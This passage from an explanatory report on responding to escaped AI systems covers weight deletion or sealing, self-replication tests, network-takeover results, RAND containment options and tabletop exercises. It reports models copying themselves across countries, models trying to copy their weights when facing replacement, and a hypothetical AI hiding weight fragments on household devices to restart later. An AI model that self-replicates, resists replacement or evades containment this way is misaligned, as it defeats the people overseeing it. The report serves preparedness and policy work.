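| 1 gigabit per second | 3.6 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 22 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2 seconds | 80 seconds |

Real transfers are somewhat slower. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the times, and compressing it to half a byte halves them. A thief could also avoid using the network, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

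Deletion has to come before any leak, because deleting the original has no effect on a copy. In the five and a half hours that OpenAI needed to begin stopping its tests in July, a 10-gigabit-per-second line could have carried a one-terabyte model almost 25 times. Limiting uploads to 10 megabits per second would lengthen a single transfer to more than nine days, but only on lines the developer controls.

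Because a company needs to act early, it is hard to decide what should trigger deletion. If it acts on a worrying test result, it may destroy a very expensive model that would never have hurt anyone.

### Four situations

| Situation | What the developer could delete | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer and its partners have the weights | Every copy, if its records are complete | The data, code and knowledge needed to train the model again |
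| A thief has the weights | Its own copies | The thief's copies |
| The developer has published the weights | Its own copies and the download page | Every copy that anyone has downloaded |
| The system has copied itself elsewhere | Its own copies | The system, still running |

Deletion can work when the weights have never left the developer and its partners, but the benefit may not last. In 2025, models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in internal tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A later evaluation of the models' skill at cyberattacks found a smaller gap, though the institute warned that this might not hold for the most recent jumps in capability. If a model is deleted to stop criminals from using it to attack hospitals, they may be able to download a similar one in less than a year. Deletion is more effective against a model that is dangerous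 because of its own aims, since another developer's equally capable model won't necessarily have the same aims.

After a theft, deleting the developer's copies would probably make things worse. The thief would still have the model, and defenders would have lost their best way to learn what it can do and test their protections against it. Wasil and colleagues warn that the government's ability to respond to an emergency may be "significantly undermined" once someone has leaked or stolen the weights of a powerful system.

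Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove every copy. Somani and colleagues add that users can modify openly available models with little oversight, so a dangerous version may differ from anything the developer tested.

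### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Until recently, researchers had either tested the skills a system would need to copy itself separately, or given it access to the machine it would copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by telling AI agents to break into another computer, install a model there and get it running without human help. The table shows the share of attempts that produced a working copy, excluding those the agent refused.

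| Model | Working copies |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (published weights) | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (published weights) | 33% |

The conditions were easy because each target had one simple flaw and no other defenses. The agents were following instructions, so the results don't measure how often a system would try this unprompted. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, but refusals are less of an obstacle with published weights because users can train them away.

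In one run, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

In a separate series of tests with the larger Qwen model, only 6% of attempts at the third copy succeeded. But a system that can keep trying needs to succeed only once, and with a 6% chance each time, 12 independent attempts give a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94^12). A defender who notices the early failures could stop further attempts, but these tests had no defenders.

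The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so they installed Qwen's instead. In a real emergency, an agent built on a closed model might likewise leave behind a weaker model with published weights that carries on with the same instructions. Deleting the closed model would not stop the weaker one. Some agents, most often those using Opus 4.6, downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. So even if investigators erased every local copy of a model with published weights, a surviving agent might be able to download it again.

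More recent tests used much harder targets, though they did not involve copying a model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended company network simulated by the AI Security Institute, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the hardest one in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over that network. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had been through a security review and contained no deliberate way in.

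Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

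None of these tests shows that a leading model could steal its own weights from its developer, whose staff would presumably be watching. But a model working inside the company may start with more access than an outside attacker, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Relying on a deletion plan that assumes the model cannot escape would be unwise.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic once had a written plan for deciding whether to delete a model. Under its 2023 policy, if a model passed a danger threshold during training before the company was ready, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights. The chief executive, the head of security and others would then decide whether the danger "merits deletion". A detailed review would follow so that the company did not repeat the mistake.

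Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, called for temporary measures if Anthropic could not yet meet the security standard a model required. One such measure was moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If temporary measures could not reduce the risk enough, the policy stated, "we will delete model weights". Anthropic expected to need this rarely, if ever.

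Anthropic has since dropped the promise. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from February, does not provide for deleting weights, and neither do the main provisions of version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. The company had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It can still choose to delete a model, but outsiders can no longer point to a condition under which it must.

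Anthropic and OpenAI also stopped using self-copying as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs of it as a reason to tighten security. In 2024 the company made it a prompt for further testing instead, saying its original threshold was too low to justify the stricter standard, and by version 3.0 of the policy it had dropped the threshold. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI likewise moved self-copying to a research category that no longer delays releases. Both companies relaxed their thresholds shortly before or while measured success rates were rising quickly, though the original thresholds may well have been too low.

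When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy, it strengthened its safeguards and security controls and later released the model. Withholding a model from the public is another alternative to deletion. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause reduces misuse by customers, but the weights still exist, and one of the models in the July attack had never been released.

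### Reasons to keep the weights

Investigators may need the model to find out what went wrong. Anthropic corrected its first explanation of its models' break-ins by rerunning parts of the incidents, which it could not have done if it had deleted the models in July. Deletion could also destroy evidence that a court needs.

A developer that deletes the weights could also retrain the model, because it still has the training data, the code and the people who know how to use them. It could rebuild a similar model in weeks or months, at great cost but with much less guesswork than the first time. If something in the training made the model dangerous, the new one may be dangerous too. Deleting the weights of OpenAI's July agents, for example, would not have changed the training that had sometimes rewarded them for breaking rules. The company could delete the data and code as well, but then it would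 have even less evidence and would probably damage its other products.

Some developers have also promised to preserve models. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because researchers may want to study old models and some users are attached to them. Anthropic also thinks models might have experiences or interests that matter morally, and that this possibility warrants some precaution. Finally, some models had acted badly in tests when they faced replacement, and a credible promise of preservation might give them less reason to resist.

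For nearly four months, until version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic was committed both to preserving weights and to deleting them in an emergency. The company has since made an exception to preservation for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. A government's deletion order would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether the company's own fear of a model would.

### Sealed storage or deletion

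Instead of deleting the weights, a developer could encrypt them, move them to drives with no network connection, and split the key so that, for example, three of five people must cooperate to use it. Everyone else would erase their copies. The model could not run, investigators could still ask for access, and the developer would not break any promise to preserve the model. Even someone who thinks models have no welfare could accept this plan because it preserves evidence.

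The disadvantage of keeping a sealed copy is that the model still exists. If the copy had a 1% chance of being stolen each year, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10%. The keyholders could also change their minds, especially if a competitor released something similar. Governments have put off destroying the last official stocks of smallpox for decades, partly because some scientists still want to study them.

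The risk of someone misusing a stored model falls as other models catch up with it, so deletion would achieve most in the first year or so. That is also when investigators most need the weights, so sealing them is usually better if the developer can keep them safe. Deletion makes more sense if the developer cannot, for instance because intruders are already in its network and nobody knows how to get them out. Anthropic's old policy also put isolation first, with deletion as the fallback.

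Sealing a copy of the weights still requires the developer to find and erase all the others, so it depends on nearly the same assumptions as deletion. Every copy must be on a machine whose owner will cooperate, and the system must not have left behind other software or models that can continue its work.

The system must also be unable to act on a warning that it will be deleted. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Staff should therefore cut the system's network access before discussing deletion anywhere it can read, including company email and chat if it works there as an assistant.

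## What could be done about a system that had already spread?

Shutting down a data center or deleting a model works only if responders can reach every copy. They could not do that if copies were running in dozens of countries, some on machines whose owners had not noticed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures the United States might take in that situation, alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs to hunt the rogue one. He assumes that officials already know they face an imminent catastrophe, so he does not cover detection.

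### Nuclear explosions in space

When a nuclear weapon explodes high above the ground, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces a radio pulse. At its strongest the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, so even a wire one centimeter long picks up 500 volts, enough to destroy small electronic components, and longer wires pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage power grids.

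Only a small area gets the full effect. Vermeer estimates that one explosion less than 100 kilometers up would produce at least three-quarters of the peak field over roughly 100,000 square kilometers. A larger warhead would not help much, because the field stops growing above a certain yield. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. If the computers that mattered were spread over a tenth of it, the number of explosions needed would be

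0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150.

The military would also have to space out the explosions, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover before it can produce another strong pulse.

Vermeer argues that such an attack makes sense only under four conditions. The pulse must disable enough of the equipment the AI system depends on. The United States must have enough suitable warheads and missiles. The pulse must harm the AI system more than it harms people's ability to fight it. Other nuclear powers must not mistake the launch for an attack on them and retaliate.

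The United States has thousands of warheads, so the second condition is probably not the hardest to meet. The first condition is doubtful because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth of its outside strength, and many large data centers are built much like that. The power lines outside are not shielded. An attack might therefore black out the surrounding cities but leave the chips undamaged, and the data centers would switch to their generators.

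Vermeer thinks the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew which sites to target, they could cut the power there instead. Otherwise, they would probably need hundreds of explosions, and nobody can predict the effects without trying it.

### Shutting down the internet

An AI system that has spread needs networks to make more copies and to coordinate the ones it has. Responders could try to cut off these networks in three ways, separately or together.

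| Target | What responders would do | Who would have to cooperate | How the AI system might get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Withdraw the announcements that tell networks where to send traffic | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Set up routes through smaller or private networks |
| The domain name system | Shut down the 13 root servers, which help turn website names into numeric addresses | The 12 organizations that run them | Use the numeric addresses directly |
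| Cables and exchanges | Disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables under the sea | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Use satellites and private links |

The root servers are the easiest target for the US government, since nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. The directory exists mainly because people find names easier to remember than numbers. An AI system would not need the names, so shutting the directory down might hinder the responders more than the system.

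Routing is a better target but harder to control. In January 2011, the Egyptian government took most of the country offline within hours by ordering a few internet providers to withdraw their routes. No government has that power over providers worldwide, and Vermeer expects monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might automatically reverse it.

He thinks that disconnecting every cable in time would be physically impossible. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. Gruetzemacher agrees that a partial shutdown would be disruptive, though he thinks the AI system would probably keep spreading.

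The effect of a partial shutdown depends on what the copies need to send. Suppose the shutdown left each copy with a connection of one megabit per second. Copying a one-terabyte model would take about three months, and copying a model of 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take two and a half days. Sending another copy a short instruction would take about a hundredth of a second. The shutdown could therefore nearly stop a large model from spreading while doing little to stop existing copies from working together.

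Shutting down the internet would immediately disrupt banks, factories, traffic control and emergency services, which all use it. The responders would need it too. When Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes in October 2021, the outage lasted about six hours, partly because its engineers had lost the tools they would normally have used to fix it. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and remove it, and organize that work without the internet.

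### AI that hunts AI

Vermeer considers specialized AI tools more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He describes two kinds. "Digital vermin", an idea from his colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on useless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer" AI would search infected machines and delete the rogue AI from them.

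Both tools would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes that if developers had built a rogue AI that could do this, they could also build a tool that could. The self-copying tests of 2026 have since made this more plausible, at least for poorly defended machines. Controlling a hunter is harder, because tight restrictions may make it lose to an unrestricted opponent, but loosening them could make it the next rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centers, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power piece by piece.

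There is a modest precedent for using one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003, a program called Blaster infected Windows computers around the world. A week later, somebody released Welchia, which also spread by itself, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks, even though it was simple software and Blaster did not resist removal.

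Vermeer suggests combining the options in layers, for example by sending out the hunters first, then shutting down the internet, and keeping the nuclear pulse as a last resort. But a shutdown could confine the hunters to where they already were, since those running in a data center need the network to reach infected machines elsewhere. Officials would have to decide how long to leave the network on for the hunters while the rogue AI was using it too.

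He concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention more important. But his study covers only what one country could do in a hurry. Governments that had planned together beforehand could act locally in many places at once, with less damage.

### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's framework is meant to help officials choose among responses that vary widely in severity. He sorts these responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt and gives different measures for adversarial and accidental incidents.

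| Class | What the response disrupts | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on how fast systems can act, steps that a person must approve |
| 1 | Important infrastructure, such as networks or groups of data centers | Cutting networks, denying the system compute, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up a national network |
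| 2 | Critical infrastructure on a wide scale | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

The measures act on the survival dependencies he lists, such as networks and power. For adversarial incidents, he asks how capable the AI system is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure. A very capable system that has just escaped may still depend on a few machines that responders can identify. He calls this brief period the self-exfiltration window. If responders miss it, they may face an equally capable system that has prepared for their next moves.

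For accidental incidents, he considers how quickly events move and how tightly the systems are connected, instead of capability. A fast failure might resemble a stock market crash caused by trading software. The slowest is "slow capture", in which people depend on AI for so many years that they lose the skills to manage without it. It is hard to see what would trip a circuit breaker in that case, because nothing happens suddenly.

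Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty. More drastic measures need approval from more senior officials. He would rarely automate a Class 2 response, because a false alarm would be catastrophic, but he might make an exception if the AI system has already left people unable to carry one out themselves.

He also suggests moving up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. Suppose that shutting down a national network would cost $10 billion and end the incident. A government that waits until losses reach $10 billion before acting loses $20 billion in total. With perfect foresight, it would have acted at once and lost $10 billion. If the incident ends by itself before losses reach $10 billion, the government avoids an unnecessary shutdown. In the worst case,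 a government following this rule loses twice as much as it would have with perfect foresight. Officials can apply the rule without estimating any probabilities.

This works only if a late shutdown is as effective as an early one. That may be true of a trading failure, but a system that copies itself could spread too widely to shut down before losses approach $10 billion, and a late response cannot bring back people who have died. In an adversarial incident, officials should therefore compare the cost of responding with a forecast of the harm still to come.

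### Removing the last copies

Containment may leave copies of the AI system intact on machines that have no power or network connection, and responders have to remove these copies before lifting containment. Gruetzemacher gives an example of how hard that could be. Before responders contain it, the system splits its weights into pieces and hides them on household devices. It also leaves behind a small program that reads the news and restarts the system when reports suggest that officials are relaxing their measures. The restarted system can then learn from its first failure. However, it would run very slowly, and the system would first need access to a great many devices.

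Rough arithmetic shows how thorough the clean-up would need to be. Suppose the system splits a one-terabyte model into 100,000 pieces of 10 megabytes each and stores each piece on 10 devices, using a million devices in all. Responders destroy a piece only when they have cleaned all 10 devices that hold it, so if they clean a share q of the devices at random, they destroy a share q^10 of the pieces.

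| Devices cleaned | Pieces destroyed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Cleaning half of the devices would achieve almost nothing, since it would remove only 0.1% of the model's weights and the model might still work without them. The model would almost certainly stop working if 35% were missing.

Gruetzemacher thinks hunter/killer AI would be more useful at this stage than during containment, because it cannot quickly cut a system off from power or networks. If the networks were still down, people would have to carry it from site to site. The only sure method he sees is to leave some of the containment in place indefinitely, such as by keeping the networks disconnected. Replacing the network and computing equipment would be nearly as certain. He doubts anyone would go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

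### Limits that an AI system cannot get around

Gruetzemacher uses "resilience" to mean both society's ability to survive drastic containment and keeping it possible to regain control, however capable the AI system becomes. To keep that possible, he wants experts to list the conditions that recovery depends on and then protect them. For example, robots might stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly sent them a cryptographic authorization, which their hardware would check. Power plants might keep a physical shutdown control that nobody could bypass over a network, and require two people to restart the plant.

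Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, hypothesize that some defenses could hold against a superintelligent system, one far beyond human intellect, because it would still be subject to the laws of physics and mathematics. Some people think that no defense could. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want each barrier to slow the attacker and make it more likely that somebody notices the attack, but they do not expect perfect protection.

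In their example, Alice sends Bob a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt newer encryption. Finally they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message. Each of them has a copy. Alice moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the next number on the list, starting again at A after Z. If the numbers are 18, 19 and 9, "YES" becomes "QXB". If they are 3, 9 and 5, "NOW" also becomes "QXB". AIvan cannot work out which message Alice sent, however intelligent it is, because every three-letter message is equally consistent with "QXB".

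The numbers in a one-time pad must be random, secret and never reused, and somebody has to deliver them safely, so the method is practical for a few critical orders but not for the whole internet. Most encryption relies instead on calculations that nobody has found a fast way to do, though nobody has proved that no fast way exists.

Recent discoveries show why this difference matters. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had independently discovered flaws in cryptography now used on the internet, in the course of tests on unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. They do not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July, researchers using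 Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme also designed to withstand quantum computers. The July result affected no system in use.

A digital signature proves who sent a message, so the robots in Gruetzemacher's example might well rely on one. An AI system cannot send data through a cut cable, but it might be able to forge a signature that experts thought was secure. Planners should therefore distinguish proven or physical limits from problems that nobody has solved yet.

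### Could an AI system persuade people to let it through?

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that people have already defeated several of the barriers suggested in the RAND proposal. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, reached computers that had no connection to outside networks. An attacker could also get past a shielded room or encryption by manipulating people. Even a one-time pad does not protect a message if an AI can persuade the recipient to hand it over.

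Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and could expose the attacker, and that requiring several people to approve an action would make persuasion even harder. The critic considers this one of the stronger parts of their case.

There is now good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than human experts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in nearly 19,000 conversations. Among people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of persuader. The effects faded greatly over the following months, but that would offer little protection in an emergency, where an AI system may need to persuade someone only once.

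These were paid volunteers with little at stake, at most a £1 bonus that some of them could give to charity. A trained official should be much harder to persuade to break a security rule. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to messages about as short and slow as the debaters' own, it did no better than coached debaters. People who control critical systems could therefore take the simple precaution of accepting only short messages, with a delay between them. That might reduce an AI system's persuasiveness to that of a skilled human, though skilled humans can still fool people sometimes.

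Suppose an AI system did have a 48% chance of persuading each of five people, independently of the others. It would persuade all five only 2.5% of the time (0.48^5), and anyone who refused could raise the alarm. But their decisions might not be independent. If a single forged order had a 5% chance of convincing everyone, the chance of persuading them all would be at least 5%, however many people had to agree.

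Requiring several people to agree can also make it easier to block a response. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of persuading any one of five officials. If all five must agree to lift containment, its chance of persuading them all is one in 100,000. If all five must agree to start containment, the system only has to persuade one of them to refuse, and its chance of success is 41% (1 − 0.9^5). If any two could start it, that chance would fall to about one in 2,000, but the system could more easily trick officials into an unnecessary shutdown. The rule for starting containment should probably differ from the rule for ending it.

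The critic also doubts that anyone could assign enough people to every weapon, water supply and internet-connected car, especially if AI improved quickly. Multi-person approval therefore seems most promising for a small number of critical controls.

### Restoring power and networks without restarting the AI system

If responders cut the power to stop an AI system, Gruetzemacher suggests disconnecting the networks before restoring power. Any surviving copy would then restart in isolation. He also recommends starting computers in a "safe mode" for checks, and thinks AI data centers may need one designed for this purpose. Engineers could then reconnect the machines in small groups. A system that expected these checks might stay inactive until they were over, so a first day without signs of it would be weak evidence that it was gone.

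Restarting a power grid is hard even without an adversary. Many power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators keep some that can start alone and use them to restart the others. The crews need to talk to each other, but phone networks also need power. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) says inadequate planning for a manual shutdown and restart may have been a key failure in the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The article recommends the US military's practice of having three backups for essential systems. For a power company, that might mean private phone lines, satellite phones and radio in case the internet fails.

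People also need food, water, medicine and heat in the meantime. Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, though he finds that no government has acted on their work. Some of it would also need adapting. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how the United States could live on its food reserves while it learned to produce food without crops, but assumes that infrastructure is undamaged. Drastic containment would leave the crops in the fields but might stop pumps, refrigerators and trucks from working. US crop production got about 20% of its energy from electricity in 2012, according to *Critical Risk Indicators (CRIs) for the electric power grid* (2021), and irrigation needs a steady supply.

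Supplies should also be close to the people who need them. After a hurricane, unaffected regions can send help, but a national shutdown would affect every region at once.

Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by whether it leaves people able to change course later. Restoring electricity quickly would not be enough if it left a few people holding emergency powers. He also hopes that a resilient society would deter an AI system from trying to take control, because the system would be less sure of succeeding. This assumes that the system is cautious, and he acknowledges that a system that expects to be replaced might take large risks anyway.

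### Measures that are useful without a rogue AI

Several of these measures would be worth having even if no AI system ever escaped.

| Measure | Useful without a rogue AI? | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Local stocks of food, water, medicine and fuel | Yes | Storms, wars, epidemics and cyberattacks |
| Backup communications and practiced manual restarts | Yes | Ransomware and blackouts |
| Post-quantum encryption | Yes | Protection against human attackers with new mathematics or quantum computers |
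| Two-person control of dangerous equipment | Yes | Fraud, mistakes and malicious staff |
| Circuit breakers for automated systems | Yes | Faulty software and runaway trading |
| A safe mode for AI data centers | Partly | Recovery from ordinary malicious software |
| Hunter/killer AI | Perhaps | Removing ordinary malicious software, if people can control it |
| A way to shut down the global internet | Hardly | Few, and a government could use it to silence critics |
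| Nuclear explosions in space | No | None |

The first few are also the most urgent. In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to an Axios report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Human criminals could carry out such attacks, so there is reason to prepare even if no AI system escapes human control.

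However, some kinds of resilience could make a rogue AI harder to shut down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, as part of a plan to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes. It focuses mainly on conflict between states. But a data center that can keep running through an enemy attack may also keep running when its own government tries to shut it down. If governments pay to protect these sites, they could make the funding conditional on a physical off switch inside each one.

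## Can a response be rehearsed before the system exists?

Most emergency responses to AI would need people from several organizations to do things they have never done together. The cheapest way to practice is a tabletop exercise, in which players take the roles of the people in charge and talk through a crisis written in advance, without touching any real equipment. A facilitator describes what has happened, the players say what they would do, and the facilitator moves the story on.

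A tabletop exercise can test the people who would respond, even when the adversary is invented. If a player orders a data center to close and nobody at the table knows which law allows it, that uncertainty about legal authority is a real problem. Players may also find that two departments each think they are in charge, or that nobody can supply the facts they need. But the exercise cannot test whether closing the data center would have worked, because the facilitator has to decide the outcome and knows no more about the future AI system than the players do.

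### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each two-hour run was designed for 10 to 16 players, who did not have to prepare. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

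In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through networks worldwide, and have begun taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

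The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving next in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because a government could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time.

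The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But strengthening infrastructure takes years, and isolating data centers is probably the only one of the three that a government could begin and finish during the crisis.

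Smith and colleagues report three main requests. Players wanted experts who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system and trace its origin, though they noted that most such experts work for AI companies. They wanted sturdier infrastructure, with backup systems and secure communications. They also wanted a prewritten plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn.

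Some disagreements were about matters a technical plan might leave out. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public. Some thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that RAND's one-week delay was realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. But the players simply received the answer. Without it, they might have spent the second turn planning for the wrong adversary.

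### Other exercises with AI scenarios

RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila used the same two-turn format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable model with published weights appeared, and the officials lost the influence they had had over a single company.

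Without agreed triggers, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risk because they had no independent way to evaluate the model. Both problems would probably arise with almost any AI system, so governments can work on them without knowing what the next one will look like.

In other exercises, a hostile state controlled the AI and used it as a weapon. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event in April with 14 technology executives. In the scenario, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders could respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools would help, and they were unlikely to recommend using fewer. *Lawmakers get taste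 of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July, members of Congress practiced responding to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Such exercises can prepare people for fast attacks, but they include a government to deter or negotiate with, which people might not have if the adversary were a rogue AI.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington in April 2025. Players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference. One player, Peter Huang, said afterward that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and that a plan covering every possible threat seemed impossible.

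The UK government may not have rehearsed a loss of control over AI. In early 2026, a member of Parliament asked how departments coordinate their preparations for one. The minister's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described research by the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for alignment projects, but did not mention an exercise or how departments coordinate. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes one official scenario that could be used for an exercise, in which AI systems with hidden goals have gained significant control over critical systems.

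Companies hold exercises too, but outsiders know little about them. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within 6 to 12 months.

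The planning Curi describes is mostly political. The companies want to educate members of Congress now to influence the laws that follow a disaster. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI may well practice stopping its models, but nothing it said to Axios shows whether it does. A company can be well prepared for a hearing in Congress without knowing how quickly it can find every running copy of a model.

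### Did pandemic exercises help in 2020?

No government has yet had to use a plan it rehearsed for a rogue AI, but pandemic planners have had to use theirs. The UK and the United States both rehearsed an influenza pandemic in the years before COVID-19.

Exercise Cygnus took place in October 2016. Participants included the health department, 12 other departments, the health service, local services and several prisons, according to the UK government's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), Hallett quotes the exercise's main conclusion that the country's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

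Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017 and agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and using more radical measures to limit transmission. The next month, the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, but officials left all three ideas out of its work plan. The ministers' committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. Planners had also paused work on an overall guide to the response so they could prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

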